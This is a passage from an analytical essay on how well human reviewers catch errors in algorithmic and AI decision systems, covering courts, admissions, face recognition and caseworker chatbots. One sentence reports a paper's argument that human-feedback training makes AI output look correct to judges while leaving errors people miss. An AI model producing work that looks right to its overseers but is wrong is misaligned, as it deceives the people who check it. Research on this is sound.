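Unlike Michigan's investigators, judges have the authority to disregard the system for their own reasons. They often do, but it is harder to say whether they use that authority well.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected did not appear.

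The leniency towards young people shows how hard it is to classify an override. A young defendant may well be more likely to reoffend and also less to blame. A judge who gives a shorter sentence because the defendant is less to blame has not made a mistake about the risk of reoffending. These overrides may have allowed some additional crime, but if the aim is a just sentence, they may still have been the best thing the judges did.

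Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found a more worrying result. After a reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant, judges imposed harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial detention grew. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that part of the increase arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely than other judges did. In Allegheny, by contrast, human discretion narrowed a racial gap that the tool would have produced. Discretion can evidently widen or narrow racial disparities, depending on what the people who exercise it know and believe.

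Nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have been safe to release, so nobody can count the errors among the Kentucky overrides. Judges may also have had information that the researchers lacked, but this would explain the pattern only if that information were systematically worse for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar records. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates. He counts this as evidence that discretion makes outcomes worse, but the evidence of unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence of inaccuracy.

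A study of sentencing in Maryland, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how judges respond to mistakes, because human errors had led to inconsistent sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, were better at correcting low scores than high ones. Reviewers who catch errors in one direction may therefore miss them in the other, and an agency that reports a single catch rate could be hiding a large difference between the two.

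### When the output hardly changes the decision

In all of these studies, researchers had to infer what officials would have done without the system, or with a different output. A randomised experiment can test this directly. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) ran one with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge received it. According to Lee and colleagues, providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on how the arrested people behaved afterwards.

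Lee and colleagues ran a different kind of experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic while applications were increasing, so it began giving admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The score estimated the applicant's chance of admission from the office's past decisions. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

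The researchers built two models with similar overall accuracy, one trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 regular admissions round, and the scores differed by about 1.5 points on average across all applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. This design avoids an ethical problem because no applicant received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

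Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. If officers were following the scores, the effect should have grown steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not. Some larger gaps appeared to help applicants and others to hurt them, which looks like chance.

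The result rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the higher score could still have increased an applicant's chances by up to about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it is less conclusive about whether the score gave some applicants a modest advantage.

The experiment can't provide a catch rate, because there is no single correct list of students to admit. But it does suggest that an error of a point or two in the scores would have changed few admissions. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated small differences as noise. Recognizing small differences as noise would be a useful skill. Giving the score little weight would also protect applicants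 from a bad score, but only because good scores would have just as little influence.

Neither experiment found officials deferring to a number, which is somewhat reassuring for supporters of human review. But if officials would have made the same decisions without the system, it has no effect on outcomes, whether it is right or wrong. Their catch rate and wrongful override rate then show how their own judgement compares with the software's, not how well they check it.

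A 2025 trial of student advising at Georgia State University, by Schechtman and colleagues, suggests that staff can use an algorithm and still contribute knowledge it lacks. According to Lee and colleagues, the trial estimated that advisers plausibly relied on information the algorithm did not have in about two-thirds of their interventions, though this does not necessarily mean those interventions were right.

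### Information, time, authority and incentives

The cases differ in what the reviewers knew, how long they had, what they were free to do and what their organisation wanted from them.

| Reviewers | Information beyond the output | Time | Authority | Incentives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the correct county records | Enough to inspect the records | Could override, with approval for top scores | Limited capacity to investigate; a missed case could harm a child | Decisions tracked the correct score better than the wrong one |
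| Michigan investigators | Sometimes contact with the claimant | Unknown | Applied the same logic trees as the software | A consultant urged less reluctance to find fraud | The agency later reversed 44% of their findings |
| London officers | Two images of a face | Little, because people walked on | Could reject any match | A presumption to intervene | Caught at most 53% of false matches |
| Cigna doctors | Patient files, apparently unopened | 1.2 seconds on average, reportedly | Could refuse to sign | Denials saved the company money | Unknown |
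| Admissions officers | The whole application | Tight, with applications rising | Full | The score was only a guide | The choice of score had little effect |

The most important difference seems to be whether reviewers had information of their own. Allegheny's workers could check a score against the records it was supposed to summarise, and admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters that the score did not reflect. London's officers had only the images the software had already compared. This fits the earlier objection to Bainbridge's argument, which used the example of a caseworker with a pay stub.

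Reviewers seem to need the authority to override a system in order to correct its errors, but that authority is not enough. London's officers were free to reject any match and still accepted most of the false ones, or close to half of them on the most favourable count. Kentucky's judges could depart from the recommended default, and their departures increased racial disparities. Michigan's investigators had to apply a rule that averaged wages, so they could not correct the errors it produced. Giving them twice as long for each case would not have prevented the 72% of reversals that came from this averaging.

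The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. The admissions officers were busy too, and they did not defer to the score, so a heavy workload does not always make people accept the software's output. But at 1.2 seconds per case, reviewers have too little time for any other condition to matter.

The comparison cannot show how much each condition contributes, because the conditions vary together and nobody assigned them at random. Allegheny's workers had good data, enough time, real authority and experience from before the tool, and no similar hotline lacked just one of these. Michigan provides the only figures from one agency with and without human involvement, but the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) notes that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. The lower reversal rate could come from the investigators'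 judgement, from what claimants told them or from the kinds of cases they received.

The results are also measured against different benchmarks, so ranking the reviewers by the percentages in the last column would be a mistake. Allegheny's benchmark is a corrected prediction, Michigan's is the agency's own second review under changed rules, and London's is an identity check that covered only the people the police stopped.

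These systems are also not typical. Michigan's figures are available because claimants sued and federal officials objected, and systems that draw such challenges are more likely to have performed badly. Allegheny's are available because the county let researchers study a fault in its own system. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are not uncommon but are seldom disclosed, and a county willing to disclose one may also train and support its staff unusually well.

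## What controlled experiments show about catching errors

In a controlled experiment, unlike in Michigan or Allegheny, researchers can know the right answer for every case and choose at random who sees the system's output.

### Forecasts about defendants

Before Green wrote his critique of oversight laws, he and Chen tested how people use risk scores. For *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss trial or be arrested again if released. A randomly chosen group also saw estimates from a statistical model that the researchers had built to resemble the tools American courts use. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew which ones had missed trial or been arrested again.

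Each forecast was scored as 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.75. Among forecasts for defendants who committed no violation, the false positive rate is the share that predicted one, using a threshold of 50%.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
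| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's estimates improved people's forecasts, but people who adjusted those estimates mostly made them worse. Only 24% of those who saw the estimates outscored the model. Participants who felt more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done on their cases. Participants gave the model 25.9% more weight when it suggested raising the risk estimate for a Black defendant than when it did so for a white one.

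In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, under several designs. The results were similar, and Green and Chen concluded that people are unlikely to recognise and discount a model's errors.

That conclusion is well supported for this kind of forecast, but the task gave participants very little information. In the second experiment, 32.3% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.781. People who saw the model's estimate averaged 0.774, and the model scored 0.803. Since the model barely beats a constant guess, the profiles can't contain much that would show a participant which estimates are off, so Bainbridge's problem applies in full.

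### Larger errors, smaller corrections

In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 ETH Zurich students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students worked from short personal profiles and could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and the students knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

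When students had to accept a recommendation unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments reduced accuracy, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's recommendations alone. Students were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

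This is the opposite of what an agency wants from a reviewer. One possible explanation is that the largest errors came from misleading profiles. If a student with excellent grades did badly on the test, the model would have predicted a high score, and so would most people reading the same profile. The reviewer would then make the same mistake as the system and see no reason to intervene. The result also somewhat supports Green's claim that the promise of oversight makes people more willing to use an algorithm, whether or not the oversight works.

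### Who was better to begin with

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). For tasks with a fixed set of options, which would include granting or refusing a benefit, the difference from the better of the two was −0.27.

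The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding human review made decisions less accurate, on average, than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from 27%, for the AI alone, to 31%. People classified bird images with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. To reduce the error rate from 27% to 10%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

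Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. Public agencies often adopt a system because they expect it to outperform their staff, so their staff may be poorly placed to judge when it is wrong. Staff review could still be useful, because averages over whole tasks can't show how staff do on cases where they have facts that the software lacks.

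Better AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

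### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited caseworkers who advise benefit claimants at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The researchers gave them difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind that clients raise. Experts had verified the correct answers. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

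The most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. That would be a large improvement for clients, but the gap between 96% and 76% means that caseworkers answered at least a fifth of the questions wrong after seeing the right answer.

Caseworkers also made the opposite mistake of trusting the chatbot too much. On easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many of them would probably have answered correctly without the chatbot, so this looks like automation bias. Making caseworkers more or less trusting in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

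### Law students checking debt cases

The most detailed recent experiment concerns default judgments, which courts can grant when the person being sued does not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff have to check each file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 default judgments won by companies that buy old debts and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to amend before judgment.

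Their Default Assistant runs on the language model GPT-4.1. It searches about 55 pages of court documents per case, marks each requirement as satisfied or not, and shows the passages that support its recommendation. A person then makes the decision.

To test it, Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. The reference answer for each requirement was the majority view of three trained research assistants working independently. Average accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and students using it took 25.9% less time per requirement. The table shows the results for each requirement, based on 204 case reviews in each group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

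| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Reduction in students' errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 44% | 18% |
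| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 30%* |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 5% | 24%* |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students alone wrongly rejected about 144 valid requirements, and students with the assistant about 76. Each group also faced 89 defective requirements. The published rates imply that students alone caught about 67 of them, and students with the assistant about 75. Six of the eight extra catches concerned a single requirement, whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Unlike the students, the court rarely rejects anything, so a tool that mainly stops people from rejecting valid claims would help it less than the accuracy figures suggest.

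In the same experiment, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students who reviewed its recommendations did about one percentage point better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, which alone should have removed more than half of its 7% error rate. Because the net gain was only about one point, they must also have changed roughly 3% or more of its right recommendations to wrong ones. At those rates, the students' corrections and wrongful overrides would cancel out at an assistant error rate somewhere between 5% and 6%. A slightly more accurate assistant could therefore have done better without the students, if their catch rate and wrongful override rate had stayed the same.

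Some students also followed bad recommendations. When the assistant was wrong, students who worked without it reached the right answer more often than those who used it. These losses were small compared with the gains from its correct recommendations.

### Why citations may help

The assistant was designed so that students could check its claims quickly. It first picks out quotations and tables, then searches for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. It then writes a recommendation from what is left. For example, a student sees a sentence giving the date of last payment, with a link to the highlighted passage in the complaint.

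A citation helps most when confirming an answer is much faster than finding it. The largest significant gains in accuracy were for dates, balances and addresses, which students would otherwise have had to search several pages to find. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the gains there were smaller and not statistically significant. Reviewers can't check a bare risk score this way, because nothing in the file can confirm it.

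Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without its citations, so their experiment can't show how much the citations contributed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. Each answer was either correct or incorrect, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on incorrect ones.

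Citations show where a system found support for its answer, but not what it overlooked. A reviewer who confirms a quotation on page 3 may never look at the document on page 48 that contradicts it. Citations also help only if people read them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links. The Default Assistant reduces this problem by showing the quotations next to its recommendation.

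### Explanations

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Explanations are supposed to let reviewers spot bad reasoning, but people who don't read them closely may take their presence as a sign that the system is competent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

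The best contrary result comes from *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which participants made a guess and then saw a language model's guess, with or without its arguments. Those who saw the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the arguments did not improve overall accuracy.

The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants saw which factors had raised or lowered a risk estimate, but this did not significantly improve their forecasts. Reviewers can learn from such a list how the model reached its estimate, but it gives them no new reason to think the estimate is wrong. Language models usually make claims about the case itself, which reviewers can check against the evidence. This difference could be why the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect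 of explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that generative AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. The later result is only an association across experiments, so it doesn't outweigh Kim and colleagues' direct test.

### Judging the case first

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the system's can compare the two, and may be less likely to read the file looking for support for the system's answer. The EDPS recommends this approach where time allows, and it did best of the designs in Green and Chen's second experiment. Compared with simply showing the model's estimate, it raised the average score from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans. It also reduced the racial gap in the model's influence on upward adjustments by 81.5%.

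These gains in accuracy are small, and the participants still did worse than the model alone. They also may not have got better at catching its errors. Average scores were higher in the designs where participants copied the model's estimate more often, so a good score could just reflect more agreement with the model.

Making a first guess doesn't prevent people from switching to a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, participants made their own guess and then moved towards the language model's, though less strongly when the model was wrong. Those who saw no arguments ended up less accurate than the model alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted how often people abandoned their first answer in an identification task to follow incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample from West Point, the US Military Academy. There was no comparison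 group that skipped the first judgement, so these figures don't measure how much making one protected people.

The approach also requires reviewers to decide the case themselves before they check anything, which would probably use up much of the time the Default Assistant saved.

### Training and warnings

Green and Chen found that telling some participants the actual outcome after each forecast made their forecasts worse, even though practice with feedback should teach reviewers where a system goes wrong. For defendants, the average score fell to 0.751, about the same as for people who never saw the model. After learning the first outcome, many participants started to make extreme forecasts, close to 0% or 100%. They seem to have concluded that good forecasts should be close to yes or no because the outcomes always were one or the other.

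More encouragingly, participants in the same experiment who judged each case before seeing the model's estimate made better first guesses than people who never saw the model (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans). Seeing a reasonable estimate after each case apparently taught them more than seeing the outcome. This training improved their forecasts, but better forecasters are not necessarily better at noticing a model's mistakes.

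A warning about automation bias works differently, by making reviewers more suspicious. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot less were more accurate when its answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right. A warning that only reduces trust should therefore raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

Reviewers also can't learn from a general warning which cases to worry about. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment knew the average size of the errors in the recommendations they received, but they still changed the worst recommendations least. A warning about a specific weakness, such as "this system often assigns wages to the wrong month", should be more useful because reviewers would know where to look.

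### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that how strong automation bias is and how long it persists appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

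This suggests that accountability could backfire if it applies only to overrides. A caseworker who must fill in a form to disagree, but can agree with one click, has an incentive to agree. Asking for a brief reason either way would be fairer, though it would slow down every case. But making agreement easier did not significantly change accuracy when Green and Chen filled in the model's estimate in advance, so that participants had to act only if they disagreed.

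Holding people accountable also doesn't give them information they lack. Green and Chen paid participants up to $2 extra for accurate forecasts, a mild form of accountability for results, and they still did worse than the model.

### How far the results carry over

The experiments differ from casework in who reviews, what is at stake, how often the system is wrong, and how long the work lasts.

| Setting | Reviewers | Stakes | Wrong outputs | Duration |
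|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, first experiment | Online workers | Bonus of up to $2 | Forecasts, so no simple error rate | 25 cases, about 20 minutes |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | No real client affected | 0% to 47%, set by the researchers | A set of quiz questions |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | A $100 gift card for taking part | About 7% of recommendations | Four hours, including training |
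| Los Angeles court, without the assistant | Experienced court attorneys | Real judgments against debtors | No AI recommendations to review | About four minutes per case, all year |

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than online recruits. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four studies all gave people with relevant expertise tasks that fitted their work, and the survey suggests that participants in the other studies often had no incentive to check. But the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study followed wrong suggestions on easy questions about their own field. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference.

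The court study allows a rare comparison between an experiment and real work on the same kind of file. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. In a sample of 92 real requests, six had such a defect, and the court had rejected none of them. The numbers are small, but the gap is far wider than the one between radiologists' performance in the laboratory and in routine work. The students had more time than the attorneys and an explicit checklist, and Worledge and colleagues think both may have helped. An estimate of live performance that assumes only a modest drop from the laboratory could therefore be much too optimistic.

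How the assistant would affect the court's attorneys is harder to predict. With only four minutes per case, they might gain more than the students did, because the assistant would find passages they now have no time to look for. They might also accept its recommendations without opening the file. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities if it limited participants to four minutes per case instead of ten.

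People tend to miss rare errors, so experiments with frequent errors may also overstate how many errors people would catch in a system that is usually right. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, the least accurate chatbot was wrong on nearly half of the questions.

Four hours is also too short to show what people do once a tool becomes routine. The company Nava developed a chatbot for caseworkers and tested it in a randomised trial and in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports large gains in accuracy in the trial, particularly for newer staff. But Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline during the pilot. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could show whether its attorneys keep checking the assistant's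 citations after seeing hundreds of correct ones.

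## Whether review gets harder as systems improve and use continues

A catch rate measured at launch describes one version of the software and one group of staff. Developers will update the software, usually to reduce its errors, and staff will get used to it. The catch rate could then fall because the remaining errors are harder to see, errors have become so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, or the reviewers have changed.

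### Errors that are harder to see

Face recognition is convenient for studying this because its operators choose how strict it is. The software turns each photograph into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are pairs of people who look more alike, at least by the software's measure.

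Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people find these pairs harder too. They used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and sorted each one's false matches into three intervals by how strict a threshold would have to be to exclude them. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each interval. Each of 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces then rated 12 pairs from one algorithm on a scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Nine of the pairs showed different people and three showed the same person.

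| False match rate of the software | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

As in the first section, d′ measures discernment, which here means how well reviewers can tell false matches from true ones. Suppose each pair gives a reviewer some impression of difference, and the impressions from false and true matches form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, the reviewer can only guess. In the least strict interval, reviewers rejected 91.5% of the false matches and 33% of the true ones, so d′ = z(0.915) − z(0.33) = 1.37 + 0.44 = 1.81. A reviewer with no bias towards either answer would judge about 82% of pairs correctly at a d′ of 1.81, and about 73% at 1.24.

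Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others that were just as accurate. In the strictest interval, the published figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, but 24% and 29% from the other two. An agency that compares vendors only on accuracy would miss this difference. However, each percentage comes from just three pairs of faces, so another three might produce a different ranking.

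A lower catch rate does not mean that more errors get through. If the software compares a million pairs of different people, a loose threshold that produces one false match per 1,000 comparisons will result in 1,000 false matches. About 900 belong to the least strict interval, 90 to the middle one and nine to the strictest, and one scores higher than any pair in the study. With a strict threshold of one in 100,000, only the ten highest-scoring false matches remain. The table's figures are based on the assumption that reviewers would accept the highest-scoring pair as often as those in the strictest interval.

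| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False matches reported | 1,000 | 10 |
| False matches that reviewers accept | about 88 | about 2 |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 91% | 79% |

The strict threshold is far safer for people whom the software might mistake for someone else, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors made at that setting. It also adds few missed matches, since all four algorithms missed 1% or fewer of the true matches at every setting.

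Review may not be worthwhile even at the strict threshold, because these reviewers rejected a third of the true matches. With a catch rate of 79%, review therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 29% of the reported matches are false. The share may well be that high when police search a large database for an unknown face, but that is very unlikely at a passport gate, where almost everyone is who they claim to be.

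The comparison between the intervals is more reliable than the individual percentages, because the same conditions applied to all three. The percentages should not be read as forecasts for a real checkpoint. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest false matches in each interval and the lowest-scoring true matches, which makes reviewers look worse than they would on typical cases. But reviewers may also look better at catching errors than they would in practice, because three-quarters of the pairs were false matches, which could have encouraged people to answer "different", and because reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided. When Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people a system's decision, they often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy.

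Professional reviewers may not do better. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) found that passport officers who used such software every day performed no better than students, although specially trained examiners did.

Whether this happens outside face recognition depends on whether the cases that are hard for software are also hard for reviewers. In face recognition, a stricter threshold removes the pairs that look least alike, which people also reject most easily. In a benefits system, a developer might fix a common error about overtime pay and leave a rare one about self-employment, and there is no obvious reason the rare error should be harder to spot in the file.

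Text written by AI, such as a summary of a claimant's case, gives more reason to worry. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises a model's work to look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. The paper is about AI systems that do research, and it doesn't measure this effect, but the argument should apply to any text from a model trained this way.

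### Errors that are rare

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare things the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with the picture search described earlier, in which the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), researchers have since found the effect in searches of luggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

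Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people miss rare targets mostly because they want more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they see less well. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller.

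Review can improve when reviewers become more reluctant to object. The imaginary reviewers in the first section caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 2% of correct decisions. At a system error rate of 1%, they turned 100 errors in 10,000 cases into 238. If they became so reluctant that they caught only 30% of errors, and their d′ stayed the same, their wrongful override rate would fall to about 0.2%. They would leave 70 errors and add 23, for a total of 93, slightly fewer than without review. Greater reluctance is a problem when a missed error is much worse than a needless objection, as in cancer screening.

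The effect may also be weaker in an office than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because repeatedly learning that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies of radiologists and airport screeners showing that the effect also occurs in professionals.

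Most of this research is about finding an object in a picture. For a reviewer, the rare thing is a wrong output, and fewer experiments have varied how often wrong outputs occur. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) varied this in a task where people looked for target letters in images, with boxes drawn around a mock model's suggestions. The more accurate the model was, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter. Their overall performance still improved, because more of the boxes were right. People who recognised that a model was poor searched the images more thoroughly.

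In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people to compare faces with the help of AI advice. They varied how many pairs showed different people, but the advice was always wrong for three of every 40 pairs. When the share of pairs showing different people fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, participants became more inclined to answer "match", but their accuracy did not change significantly. This is not good evidence against the previous finding, because AI errors never became rarer. The 5% condition also contained only two pairs of different people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

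How the software presents its answer may also matter. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 10% of the face pairs showed different people. Participants who saw only the software's verdict leaned more towards "match" and were more overconfident on difficult pairs than those who saw a similarity score. However, the two groups were equally accurate, and the software made no mistakes for them to catch.

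Adding reviewers does not reliably solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined up to seven human labels for each image, which usually reduced the share of targets missed. This failed in a condition where targets made up 10% of the images and individuals already missed more than half of them, because combining labels cannot correct a mistake that most people make. Laux's suggestion of a third reviewer therefore works best for errors that most reviewers would catch.

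Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing people up and forcing them to slow down. The only one that increased detection was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Seeded errors are similar in that they make wrong outputs less rare.

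### Attention and trust

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events may be too pessimistic for office work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A caseworker whose attention lapses can likewise go back to the file.

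They have to notice the lapse first, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Caruso and colleagues, because a distracted person should be worse at telling targets from other things, not just slower to report them. Both explanations may be partly right, but they call for different responses, since breaks might help a distracted reviewer but not a reluctant one.

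Reviewers' trust can change within a single session. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people, and found that wrong labels made participants less accurate. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary, the labels influenced participants even when they were told to ignore them. After a round in which every label was right and participants got feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong labels returned.

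Reviewers can reasonably rely more on a system that keeps being right, but this is risky because their good experience comes mostly from ordinary cases, while the errors may be concentrated in unusual ones. Trust also doesn't always grow. Virginia's judges used risk scores less over time, and caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to use Nava's chatbot less as the pilot went on. An agency therefore can't adjust a result measured at launch by assuming that its staff will become more trusting.

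### Loss of skill

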